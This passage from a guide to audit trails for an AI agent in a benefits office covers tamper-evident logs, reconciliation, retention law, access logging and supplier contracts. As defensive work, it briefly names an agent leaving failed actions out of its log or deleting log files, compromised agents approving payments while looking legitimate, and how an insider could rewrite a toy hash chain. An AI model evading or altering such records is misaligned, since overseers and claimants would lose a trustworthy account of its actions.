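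The chain of thought can still save investigators time. If it contains "the payslip is quarterly", they can look for that specific mistake in the other cases and confirm it from the payslips. The office could store the chain of thought where the supplier's terms allow, label it as model output and limit access to the people who investigate faults. The absence of anything suspicious in it is no reason to close an investigation.

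## Protecting the audit trail from alteration and gaps

The tribunal hearing the claimant's appeal can trace her £25 cut back to a payslip through thirteen linked event records. It can rely on them only if nobody has since altered the recorded wage and no record is missing. Cryptography is good at exposing changes to stored records but does little to expose events that nobody recorded, so the office also needs simpler checks, such as counting records, to find those gaps.

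### Who could change or suppress a record

Crosby and Wallach warned in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that insiders with high-level access may want to act without leaving a record or to rewrite past records. They thought preventing this might be impossible and argued that designers should guarantee detection instead. A tamper-evident store lets people detect afterwards that someone has altered or removed a record.

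| Who | What they might do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Leave a failed action out of its own log, or delete log files | The gateway writes the records, and the agent has no access to the store |
| An administrator | Edit the store, or switch logging off for an hour | Separate administrators for the store, and checkpoints held outside the office |
| A supplier | Drop the records of a fault it would have to pay for | The office receives its own copy of each record at once |
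| An approver | Rewrite her reason, or deny that she approved a cut | She signs with her own key, and can correct a record only by adding another |
| An intruder | Delete the traces of a break-in and write false records | Keys that change after each record, and an alarm when records stop arriving |
| The records team | Alter a record as a favour to a colleague | Checkpoints held outside the office |

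An agent with a tool for clearing disk space might delete old logs without any bad intentions. A supplier that operates the log could have a reason to tamper with it, since, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) points out, a log's operator may gain by leaving out an entry or by adding one and removing it later.

### Append-only storage and separate administrators

With append-only storage, the gateway's account can add records but cannot change or delete them. If an officer notices that she gave the wrong reason for a cut, she adds a correction that links to the old record, and both remain. This prevents the agent and the approver from altering or deleting records, but whoever administers the store can still do so by changing the permission.

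Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, say that no cryptographic method can prevent log entries from being deleted, and that only write-once hardware, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout, can. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Many write-once products, however, use ordinary disks with software that blocks overwriting, and an insider with full privileges and physical access may be able to bypass it. Someone could also replace a recordable disc with a new one that has different contents.

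The office should therefore also put the store in a separate administrative domain, with its own accounts, administrators and backups, so that the people who run the agent cannot log in to the store and one stolen password does not give access to both systems. The gateway sends each record to the store as soon as it writes it, so if an intruder takes over the gateway at noon, the morning's records are already in the store.

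Control AU-9 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. Optional additions include write-once media, storage on a separate system, cryptographic protection and a requirement that two people authorise a deletion. For moderate-impact systems, NIST's standard selection adds only a limit on which privileged users may manage the logs. It adds separate storage and cryptographic protection for high-impact systems. An office with a moderate-impact system could therefore meet AU-9 even if its own administrators could still rewrite the trail unnoticed.

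### A hash chain with three records

The gateway already uses a hash function to tie an approval to one exact action. The store can use the same function to tie each record to all earlier ones. It computes each new fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint, which makes a chain.

SHA-256 is too laborious to work by hand, so this example uses a simpler rule. Each new fingerprint is the previous one multiplied by 31, plus the weekly award in the new record, divided by 997, keeping only the remainder. The chain starts from 1. An officer approves three cuts, but in the second she accepts £101 when the right figure was £110. A week later, a friend in IT changes her approval record to £110 so that the payment system appears to have made the mistake.

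| Record | Award as first recorded | Fingerprint | Award after the change | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £95 | 126 | £95 | 126 |
| 2 | £101 | 19 | £110 | 28 |
| 3 | £88 | 677 | £88 | 956 |

If the friend changes only the award, the stored fingerprint of 19 no longer matches the record, and anyone who reruns the rule will notice. If he replaces 19 with 28, the mismatch moves to record 3, so he must also replace 677 with 956. The whole chain is then consistent, and only someone who noted 677 beforehand can detect the change.

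Under the toy rule, the friend could restore the last fingerprint to 677 by changing the third award to £806. SHA-256 does not have this weakness.

Deleting records from the end of the chain is easier than changing one in the middle. If the last of three records is deleted, the first two still form a valid chain. The store therefore needs to keep a count of its records, and someone else needs to know that count.

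### Keys that change after each record

Schneier and Kelsey designed a stronger chain for machines that an attacker may one day take over, such as an electronic wallet that contacts its bank only occasionally. They also published it as a journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). It works as follows:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key.
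2. For each record, the logging machine extends the hash chain. It then computes an authentication code from the new fingerprint and the current key, which nobody can do without that key.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. Since nobody can run the hash backwards, the new key does not reveal the old.
4. To close the log, it writes a final record and erases the last key.
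5. The trusted machine knows the starting key, so it can derive all the later keys and check every code.

If an intruder takes over the gateway at 11:30, he finds the key for the next record but cannot compute a valid code for the approval at 11:19. He can delete the morning's records but cannot forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the loss when it next receives the log. The closing record prevents him from cutting the log short and pretending that it ended at 11:00. Only a record that the gateway was still writing when he took over may be unprotected.

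From 11:30 onwards, the intruder controls what the gateway records, a limit that Schneier and Kelsey accept. They say their method is of interest only where the logging machine lacks a constant, reliable connection, because a machine with one can send each record to the trusted machine at once. The benefits office has such a connection on most days, so its main defence is to copy records promptly. The changing keys protect records that wait at the gateway during a network failure.

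The logging machine also encrypts each record with a separate key that depends on the record's type. The trusted machine can therefore give a reader the keys for approvals without those for medical evidence, which is useful when an audit trail has several kinds of reader.

Machines can also record each other's latest fingerprints in their own logs. The three towns that monitor one another in a ring could do this every evening. If someone later rewrote last month's records in one town, those records would no longer match the old fingerprints in the other two towns' logs.

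### Merkle trees and short proofs

A tribunal checking one record against the last fingerprint in a chain has to work through every later record. Crosby and Wallach replace the chain with a form of Merkle tree, which makes the check much shorter.

The best-known system of this kind protects websites. When a browser opens a secure site, the site presents a certificate from a certification authority, a company that vouches for the site's identity. An authority may mistakenly give an impostor a certificate for someone else's site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of these certificates, where a site's owner can look for any she did not request. The logs help people discover wrong certificates but do not prevent authorities from issuing them.

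Take a tree of seven records. The store hashes each record, then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. Record 7 has no partner, so it joins the pair 5–6 one level up, while the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 join each other. A last hash combines the two groups into a single fingerprint, the root. To prove that record 4 is in the tree, the office hands over the record and three fingerprints:

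1. The tribunal hashes record 4.
2. It combines the result with the fingerprint of record 3.
3. It combines that with the fingerprint of the pair 1–2.
4. It combines that with the fingerprint of the group 5–7, and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, record 4 was in the tree with exactly these contents when the store computed the root. A proof for a tree of *n* records needs at most log₂ *n* fingerprints, rounded up.

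If the office's agent works every day of the year, its 20,000 daily actions produce 7.3 million records. That number lies between 2²² (4.2 million) and 2²³ (8.4 million), so a proof takes up to 23 fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, they total 736 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph. If the agent works only 250 days, it produces 5 million records, and a proof still takes up to 23 fingerprints. Recording each action before and after it happens would double the number of records and add one fingerprint to the proof.

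With a hash chain, the average proof for the same year would need 3.65 million fingerprints, or 117 MB. Similarly, Crosby and Wallach report that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 KB with a tree and 800 MB with a chain. Their prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so adding the office's daily records would take about 11 seconds.

For an office of this size, the saving is convenient but not essential. The year's records, at 4 KB each, fill 29 GB, and an auditor's computer could recompute a whole chain in minutes. The tree is more necessary for a national service with a thousand times as many records, or for any body that must answer many separate requests for proof.

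A proof for one record could reveal personal data in another. The proof for record 4 contains the fingerprint of record 3, which may concern another claimant. If record 3 is short and predictable, someone could hash likely versions of it until one matches the fingerprint. The store can prevent this by adding a random number to each record before hashing it.

The office can also use the tree to prove that it has only added records to the store. Suppose an outside body kept the root when there were three records, and there are now seven. The office sends it four fingerprints, for the pair 1–2, record 3, record 4 and the group 5–7. The outside body rebuilds the old root from the fingerprints for the pair 1–2 and record 3, and the new root from all four fingerprints. If these match the root it kept and the current root, the first three records are the same in both trees. For the full year, this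 proof takes at most 24 fingerprints.

### Checkpoints outside the office

All of this depends on someone beyond the administrator's reach having an earlier root. The store can produce a signed checkpoint, which is a short statement of the number of records, the root and the time, with a digital signature. The office could lodge it as follows:

1. Every hour, the store signs a checkpoint and sends it to the monitoring unit and the national audit body.
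2. Each recipient notes when it arrived and checks a proof that the store has only added records since the previous one.
3. The recipients compare their copies.

The comparison guards against a store that shows different bodies different trees, each with valid proofs. For example, the audit body's tree might include a certain refusal that is missing from the tribunal's. Certificate Transparency has this weakness. Laurie and colleagues say that a misbehaving log can evade the checks by showing different people different views, so users have to trust each log. They leave the remedy to other work. Crosby and Wallach have recipients share the signed roots with each other and assume that at least one auditor is honest. They also suggest publishing roots in a newspaper, which would be safe for a benefits office because a root discloses nothing about any claimant.

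Until the next checkpoint goes out, an administrator can alter the newest records. If the agent works ten hours a day, an hourly checkpoint leaves at most about 2,000 records exposed. The store can shorten this period for important records by returning a signed receipt at once, as certificate logs do. The gateway would keep the receipts for the 40 daily reductions. If the store could not later prove that it held one of those records, the receipt would be evidence that it had failed to keep the record.

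Somebody also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if the operator knows that nobody will audit a root. They allow for random checks, which are better at catching repeated tampering than a single instance. If auditors check one checkpoint in ten, an administrator who tampers with 50 of them has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, but one who tampers with only one has a 90% chance. A single hidden record may be the one a claimant needs. Each check takes less than a kilobyte of data, so the monitoring unit may as well check every checkpoint.

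A mismatch shows that someone changed the records, but not who did it. It also does not restore the original text, so the office needs a second copy stored elsewhere.

### Records that are missing or false

A store can protect only the records it receives. If a supplier's engineer changes an award directly in the payment database and nobody records it, every proof will still succeed. The store also fingerprints false records in the same way as true ones, and Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious source could insert garbage. With agents, a record may be accurate and still mislead. Enterprise Security Tech reports on guidance that describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

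Sequence numbers reveal when records are lost on the way to the store. The gateway numbers its records from 1 each morning, and if the store receives 18,401 and then 18,403, the store raises an alert about 18,402. Each source needs its own series because a shared one would require the systems to agree on every number. The method cannot detect an action that the gateway never numbered, and it gives no warning when records stop arriving altogether.

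The office can use heartbeats to detect when logging stops. Every minute, even when the agent is idle, the gateway sends a short record with the time and its latest sequence number. If three minutes pass without one, the store alerts the monitoring unit. The unit can then tell whether the agent is idle or someone has switched off the logging. However, an intruder who controls the gateway can keep sending heartbeats while leaving out the actions that matter.

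Reconciliation is the strongest of these checks because it uses records that the gateway does not control. The evening comparison of approvals with payment changes is one form of it. To find missing records, the monitoring unit should do it in this way:

1. Take the list of changes from the payment system's own database, through an account that the agent's administrators cannot alter.
2. Include the changes made by every account. A list restricted to the agent's account will omit a change that the agent, or an engineer, made under another name.
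3. Match the changes one by one, by transaction number, claim and amount. If the payment system lists 200 changes and the gateway also lists 200, one missing record and one invented record may have cancelled out.
4. Check the totals. Suppose that weekly awards stood at £6,000,000 in the morning and that the day's listed changes reduce them by £1,240. The total should now be £5,998,760. If it is £5,998,735, someone has cut £25 a week without leaving an entry in the list.

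Two errors can offset each other in a total, so checking totals supplements the matching but cannot replace it. Lookups don't change any balance, so the unit has to check them by comparing the gateway's records with the claim system's log of who opened which file. For letters, it has to compare the gateway's records with those of the mail system.

Reconciliation cannot verify the facts behind a change. If the claimant's employer reported the wrong wage, all the systems will contain the same wrong figure. Only someone who goes back to the evidence or asks the claimant will find the mistake.

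### Evidence of who acted

An approver may accept that the record is intact but deny that she gave the approval. Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough to refute that denial. NIST's control AU-10 requires such evidence for the actions an organisation selects, and it covers both individuals and processes acting on their behalf. That wording fits an AI agent, as long as the evidence links the agent to the person it acts for. NIST requires AU-10 by default only for high-impact systems, which means many offices have never had to meet it.

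NIST has not settled how to protect AI agents' logs from tampering. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". They also asked how to ensure non-repudiation for agents' actions and connect those actions to a human authorisation. They recommended no method for either. The standards they listed for possible use deal with identity and access, and none is a standard for tamper-evident logs.

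A gateway outside the agents' control can log their actions more reliably than the agents can. Neither Schneier and Kelsey nor Crosby and Wallach thought software could make a log tamper-proof. An agent can record only its own account of its intent, which may not match what drove the action.

Comments closed on 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, puts the number of formal responses at over 600. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, announces a summary of the comments and invites further ones on a rolling basis. (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the project page's term for AI.)

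NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the comments, is more definite about what weakens non-repudiation, including agents that work under a person's own login. Many agents also carry bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a log entry made with one shows only that somebody had the token. Existing standards can tie a token to a key that only one agent holds, so that a thief cannot use the token without the key. NIST adds that people often leave tokens readable in logs. The gateway should remove them before it writes a record, because otherwise anyone who reads the audit trail could use them to act as the agent.

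Too many approval requests do similar damage, because an officer who clicks "allow" by reflex leaves valid evidence of a decision she hardly made. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace an agent's action and contest it afterwards, but they find few documented deployments that reliably allow both. A benefits office that relied on AU-10 to hold an officer to her signature would also need to let her challenge it, for instance by showing that the approval page left out the claimant's letter.

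### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office, a state-owned company in Britain. It involved no AI. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent contractors, entered their transactions in it from 1999, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. By 2015, prosecutors had brought cases against more than 900 of them, based largely on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of these cases.

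The Post Office long denied that anyone could alter a branch's transactions from outside. In December 2019, in a civil action by about 550 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the original version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, staff could insert a transaction at the branch's own counter, and it would look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. A hash chain would have protected that entry from later alteration but would not have shown that it was attributed to the wrong person.

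Fujitsu kept poor records of this access. For years, until 2015, its logs of the most powerful user accounts showed when someone had logged on and off but not what they had changed, so nobody could reconstruct all the earlier interventions for the court.

The branch transactions themselves went into a protected archive. Fujitsu calculated a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, for each file it stored and recalculated it when retrieving the file. Its staff described these controls in witness statements for prosecutions. A matching checksum was evidence that a file had not changed since it entered the archive, but not that the transactions in it had taken place. In 2015, for example, a fault left a screen open at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, and the subpostmistress confirmed one delivery of £8,000 in cash four times. Horizon recorded all four, and her accounts showed £24,000 that did not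 exist.

The Post Office could request extracts, known as ARQ data, from the archive. In many prosecutions it never obtained them or did not disclose them to the defence, and relied on the shortfall in the branch accounts. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

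Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to properly investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data were always accurate.

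Separate accounts for support staff and a full log of their changes would have shown who had altered a branch's figures. A comparison with the sender's records would have shown that £8,000 was delivered once, not four times. Stronger seals on the archive would have helped the subpostmasters very little. The benefits office's supplier will sometimes need to repair data too. Its engineers should do so under their own names, with an official's approval, and the evening reconciliation should list their changes alongside the agent's.

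## Retaining, disclosing and deleting the records

The records of the claimant's case contain her wage, her payslip and the name of the officer who cut her award. She needs them if she appeals, an auditor may want them next year, and an archivist might want to keep some of them permanently. But an intruder or a nosy member of staff could also read them for as long as they exist. A single retention period would be too short for some records and too long for others, so the office has to set one for each type.

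### Retention duties in EU law

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but sets no retention period. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the bodies that use the systems, for the logs they control. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page also requires the period to suit the system's purpose. Six months is too short for a benefits agent's logs if claimants have a year to appeal.

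These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Public authorities whose systems are already on the market may have until August 2030, the date in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), but a significant change to a system's design can end that grace period, so an agent that gets a new model every few months might lose it quickly.

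The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, instead limits retention. Under the storage limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires. The rule sets no fixed period, so the office must be able to justify each period it chooses. A claimant can ask the office to erase her data under Article 17. The office can refuse while it needs the data to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim, but not merely because they may be useful one day.

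### US log retention after M-21-31

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31 in 2021, after several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate intrusions such as SolarWinds. The memorandum set baselines of 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage for priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

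OMB's director rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026 in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), because most agencies had found it neither feasible nor cost-effective to keep vast quantities of logs without a clear use. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable logs immediately but may first have to load retrievable ones from an archive. CyberScoop reported that at least one analyst feared the new memorandum would do harm. An obvious danger is an intruder who goes unnoticed for more than a year. The memorandum is also inconsistent, because its baseline requires six months of searchable logs, while the "advanced" level that agencies must reach by mid-2027 requires only three.

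The new periods do not override records schedules, which set when an agency may destroy each type of record. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) sets a 30-month retention period for the event logs that M-21-31 required. The National Archives was still drafting a revision in June 2026, according to its *GRS Status Updates* (2026). An agency that deletes these logs after a year complies with the memorandum but may breach the schedule, so keeping them for 30 months seems safer until the revision appears.

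These periods are all for investigating attacks on computers, and a benefits appeal may need other records for longer. NIST's control AU-11 covers audit records more broadly but leaves each organisation to set the period, which must fit its retention policy and support later investigations.

### When prompts and outputs become official records

Public-records law can require an agency to keep material that data protection law would have it delete. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* of 21 August 2026, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Prompts, outputs and audit trails are likely to become records once an agency captures them and uses them for official business, and the agency may then destroy them only under an approved schedule. If an employee asks a chatbot early research questions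 and never uses the answers, the exchange is probably not a record. A log of an employee's AI use is a record if the security department captures it to investigate that employee.

The five common uses in the guidance are research, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and revisions. None involves an agent that takes actions, but the same tests give a fairly clear answer for such an agent. When an agency uses an agent's records to support a benefit cut, it has relied on them for a decision, holds them in its own systems and needs them to meet its legal obligations.

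The "intermediary" category could cause trouble because an agency is allowed to destroy an intermediary record as soon as it has created the later record that depends on it. An agency might put the text the model received in this category and delete it when the decision letter goes out. That text shows which facts the agent had, so the agency should instead keep it under the retention schedule for the case.

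U.S. Army (2025) guidance covers all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content. It warns that people could use AI tools to circumvent records rules and freedom-of-information law on a large scale. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* also lists prompts, instructions, parameters and outputs as types of AI record.

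### A retention schedule for the benefits office

Suppose claimants have a year to appeal, an appeal can take two more years, and the office can reclaim an overpayment for six years. These invented rules lead to the following schedule.

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event records of every case, with approvals | 7 years after the decision | The office can reclaim money for six years, and a case that changed nothing may have caused the overpayment |
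| Text the model received, if a payment changed | 3 years | A year to appeal and two years to finish the appeal |
| Text the model received, in other cases | 15 months | A year to appeal, and three months for late letters |
| Chain of thought | 6 months | Weak evidence that may hold much personal data; six months meets the AI Act's minimum |
| Alerts and halts | 3 years | Auditors need to compare several years |
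| Incident files | 3 years after the last follow-up | The US schedule uses the same period |
| Heartbeats and network logs | 12 months | Investigators may discover an intrusion late |
| Log of who read the records | 7 years | Claimants may ask about old lookups |
| Versions of instructions, rules and settings | As long as any record that refers to them | A reference to version 14 is useless without version 14 |
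| Fingerprints, checkpoints and signing certificates | Until the last record they verify has gone | Nobody can check the records without them |

The National Archives gives a similar warning about the last row. If an agency destroys the records behind a digital signature while it still keeps the signed document, it can no longer use the signature to verify the document.

Retention periods need an exception for disputes. When a claimant appeals, the records team puts a hold on her case, and the software deletes nothing in it until the appeal is over. When engineers find a fault, the hold should cover every case that involved the faulty version or source. The people whose work is under investigation should not be able to lift the hold.

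The shorter periods matter most for the text the model received, which contains the payslips and messages. The office handles 250,000 cases a year. If it kept every case's text for seven years, an intruder could eventually find the text of 1.75 million cases. Under the schedule, the total would be 400,000, made up of 150,000 cases that changed a payment (50,000 a year for three years) and 250,000 that did not (200,000 a year for 15 months).

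Deletion can also destroy evidence that would have helped claimants. Subpostmasters began to use Horizon in 1999, and the High Court's judgment on its faults came twenty years later. Under the benefits office's schedule, the earliest case records would have been deleted by then unless someone had put a hold on them. Keeping every record longer would guard against this but expose everyone's data for decades. A better compromise is to keep the settings and fault reports for much longer, since they contain little about individual claimants.

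Old records also have to be usable. In a guide to logging published in August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that retention is not enough if staff cannot search the right data in time, but said that keeping everything in expensive storage is often unnecessary (Federal News Network, *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging*, 2026). The benefits office could keep records searchable for the first 15 months, then move them to an archive from which staff can load a case within a day.

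CISA also advises against using a security analytics platform as the only long-term store for logs. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) explains that such platforms process events on arrival and may lose detail. CISA treats AI outputs in the logging process as derived data and recommends that agencies preserve their link to the original records. If a monitoring tool summarises a case, the office should therefore never delete the underlying records and keep only the summary.

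### Deleting content without breaking the trail

In a hash chain or tree, deleting a payslip from an old record would look like tampering, because the record would no longer match its fingerprint. The office can avoid this by separating personal content from the rest of the record at the start:

1. The gateway puts personal items, such as the wage and the payslip, in a separate content store, each with its own random number.
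2. It computes a fingerprint of each item together with its random number.
3. It writes a short record with these fingerprints, the time, the action, the versions and the links to other records. Only this short record enters the tree.
4. When an item's period ends, the office deletes the item and its random number. The short record stays the same, so the tree still verifies.
5. The store adds an event record of the deletion, with the line of the schedule that allowed it and the two people who approved it.

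Step 5 matches the highest level of OMB's maturity model, which requires "two-gate approvals" for retiring logs.

The random number has to be deleted too, because anyone who still had it could fingerprint all 1,001 whole-pound wages from £0 to £1,000 in well under a second and find the one that matches. But deletion can also disadvantage the claimant, because if she later produces her own copy of the payslip, nobody can confirm that it is the one the agent used.

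After seven years the office can also delete the short record, leaving only its 32-byte fingerprint in the tree. At five million records a year, the fingerprints add 160 MB a year. Each fingerprint shows that a record once existed at its position and lets people verify the remaining records, but contains nothing readable about the deleted one.

Backups need a different method, especially on write-once media, where nobody can delete individual files. The office can encrypt each case's content with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or the decrypted text.

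The short record can also replace case number 4471 with a pseudonym, such as a random code. The records team keeps the list that connects codes to cases, so a monitor can follow a pattern without knowing whom it concerns. The record is still not anonymous, because even without the list, someone with access to the payment system could find a £25 cut at 11:19:42 and read the claimant's name beside it. GDPR therefore still applies to the short record, so it needs its own deletion date.

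Separate fingerprints also help with redaction. Suppose the claimant asks for her records, and one includes her former partner's new address. The office can give her that record with the fingerprint in place of the address and withhold the random number. She can then check the rest of the record against the tree, which she could not do if the address were just blacked out on a printout.

Some data should never enter the trail. According to Swish's *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, CISA recommends a single controlled point for decisions on minimisation, redaction and sharing. In the benefits office, that could be the gateway, which already removes access tokens and could also remove full bank account numbers. When the office deletes a record such as a payslip, it also has to find and delete any copies outside its main store, such as those in the agent's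 own notes.

Records are at particular risk when an agency shuts down an agent. The Australian government's agentic AI addendum, published by the Digital Transformation Agency, tells agencies to remove or repurpose the logs, tools and resources unique to each agent they shut down. Administrators who follow this too literally may delete the logs while claimants can still appeal against the agent's decisions. They should first move the logs to the main store, where the ordinary retention periods apply.

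### Who may read what

| Reader | What they may read | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | The facts, rule and reasons in her case, and when and why anyone opened her file | No data about other people |
| The approver | The case before her, with the original evidence | No browsing outside her own cases |
| The monitor | Short records of all cases, and the content of samples and alerts | No bulk export of content |
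| The auditor | Everything in her sample, and the log of readers | No changes, and no access after the audit |
| The supplier | Versions, error codes and timings | Content only for a named fault, with approval |
| A freedom-of-information requester | Standing rules, totals and redacted records | No one else's personal data, and nothing that would help an attacker |

Once the AI Act's duties apply, the claimant must also learn that a high-risk system helped to decide her case, under Article 26(11).

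Access to content should end with the task that justified it. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) sets this out for cloud services that US federal agencies use. Access to log data depends on the person's role and the sensitivity of the data, and begins only when the person needs it. For example, a supplier's engineer investigating one fault might get access to ten cases for four hours.

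Freedom-of-information requests about the agent's rules will be harder to decide than requests about individual cases. The public has a good claim to know that the agent can raise awards by up to £40 a week without an officer. However, publishing that nobody checks whether the payslip is genuine would show fraudsters what to forge. The office could publish the limit and withhold the fact that this check is missing, but it should tell the auditor both. Officials who use AI to search for requested documents create further records. The National Archives gives the example of an agency that decides to keep the officials' prompts in the request file in case it later has to document the search.

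### Logging the readers

Reading a record does not change it, so the trail will still verify if an officer looks up a neighbour's medical evidence. Only a log of who opened the record can reveal that she did so. The Cloud Security Alliance's control on access to audit logs, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes it, requires cloud providers and their customers to restrict access and make every access traceable. Each entry in the access log should give the reader, the time, the case and a reason, such as an appeal number. The office's records team should not be able to edit the entries about its own reading, so these should go to the monitoring unit as well.

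The log also lets the office answer people who ask who has looked at their data. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a former employee of a Finnish bank who was also a customer had learned that colleagues consulted his customer data several times in late 2013. In May 2018, just after GDPR took effect, he asked the bank who had consulted it, when and why, and the bank refused to name them, according to the CJEU. Mondaq reports that the court held he was entitled to know when and why staff had consulted his data, but not necessarily who they were. He could obtain the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the court would also weigh the employees' rights. Mondaq's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files* describes a stricter practice, in which the answer should generally name the employee who made the search.

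The benefits office should count its agent's lookups as consultations too. The answer it gives a claimant might list the agent at 10:02, to recalculate her award, an approver at 11:07, and a monitor the next day, for a quality sample. The office can name the agent because software has no privacy to protect. There is also a stronger case for naming the officer who made the decision than a colleague who only looked at the file, since the claimant may need the name to challenge the officer's authority.

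The US schedule requires agencies to keep access records for six years after a user's account closes if the system needs "special accountability". National Archives guidance lets each agency decide which systems those are. A system that holds wage records and medical evidence would probably qualify.

### How far the office may watch its staff

The trail also shows how each officer works. If officers take 12 minutes on average to approve a reduction and one takes 90 seconds, she is probably not comparing the payslips with the register. The office has a good reason to find this out. But if managers use the same figures to rank officers by speed, she will rank first, and her colleagues will learn to spend less time reading the documents.

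The office should therefore write down what it may use these records for before it collects them, and rule out using them to set speed targets or pay. Monitors can work with team totals and with pseudonyms in place of officers' names. If one officer's approvals cross a set limit, such as 20 in 20 minutes, someone outside her line of management can agree to reveal her name. She should then see the records and have a chance to explain them, because she may have prepared all 20 cases the day before. Pseudonyms achieve little in an office with two approvers, where everyone knows who was working on a given day, so the limits on use matter more there.

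Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The duty covers workers who are "subject to" the system, and it is debatable whether this includes an officer who approves an agent's proposals. The office should tell her about the records anyway, because she may otherwise first learn of them when someone uses them against her.

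### Contract terms for a supplier's records

If a supplier runs the agent on its own computers, the office may have little legal duty to keep the logs and no copy to show a tribunal. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the supplier and the office to keep only the logs that each controls. The US National Archives says an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a third-party platform passively retains. The office still has to answer for the decision. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* holds agencies accountable for meeting its requirements even when an outside provider builds or supplies the system.

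The contract should settle at least these points:

- Ownership: the office owns the event records, prompts, outputs and text the model received. The supplier may use them to run and repair the service, but not to train models.
- Export: the supplier sends each record to the office at once and can export any case within two working days. The format is open and documented, and includes the links, fingerprints and random numbers. Article 13 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to describe how deployers can properly collect the logs.
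- Disputes: the supplier preserves the records and hands them over without a fee for each extract, even if the dispute is with the supplier or the office has withheld payment. The claimant's expert gets access on the same terms as the office's.
- Incidents: the supplier reports breaches, missing records and unannounced changes of model within 24 hours. GDPR gives the office 72 hours to report a personal data breach once it knows of one. Notice has to run the other way too, since Article 26(5) will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.
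- After the contract ends: the supplier keeps its copies until the office has verified a full export, then deletes them, including backups. For the seven years of the schedule, it must also explain the records and give evidence about them.

US federal agencies need a further contract term requiring the supplier to be able to produce logs in a usable form. OMB's memorandum also covers systems that third parties operate for an agency, and CISA or the FBI can request the logs after a suspected compromise.

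A promise to keep records is worth little if the supplier goes bankrupt, so the continuous copy is the most valuable of these terms. A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract for a small town, but the town can still buy jointly with its neighbours, or route the agent's tool calls through its own gateway and keep those records itself. If the supplier refuses even to disclose which version of the model ran, the town should not let the agent prepare cuts to anyone's benefits.

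## Monitoring agents in operation and acting on findings

An agent can underpay claimants for months while a complete audit trail goes unread. The monitoring unit is separate from the benefits division so that nobody checks their own approvals. It has to notice the fault among 20,000 mostly proper actions a day, then report it to someone who will act on it.

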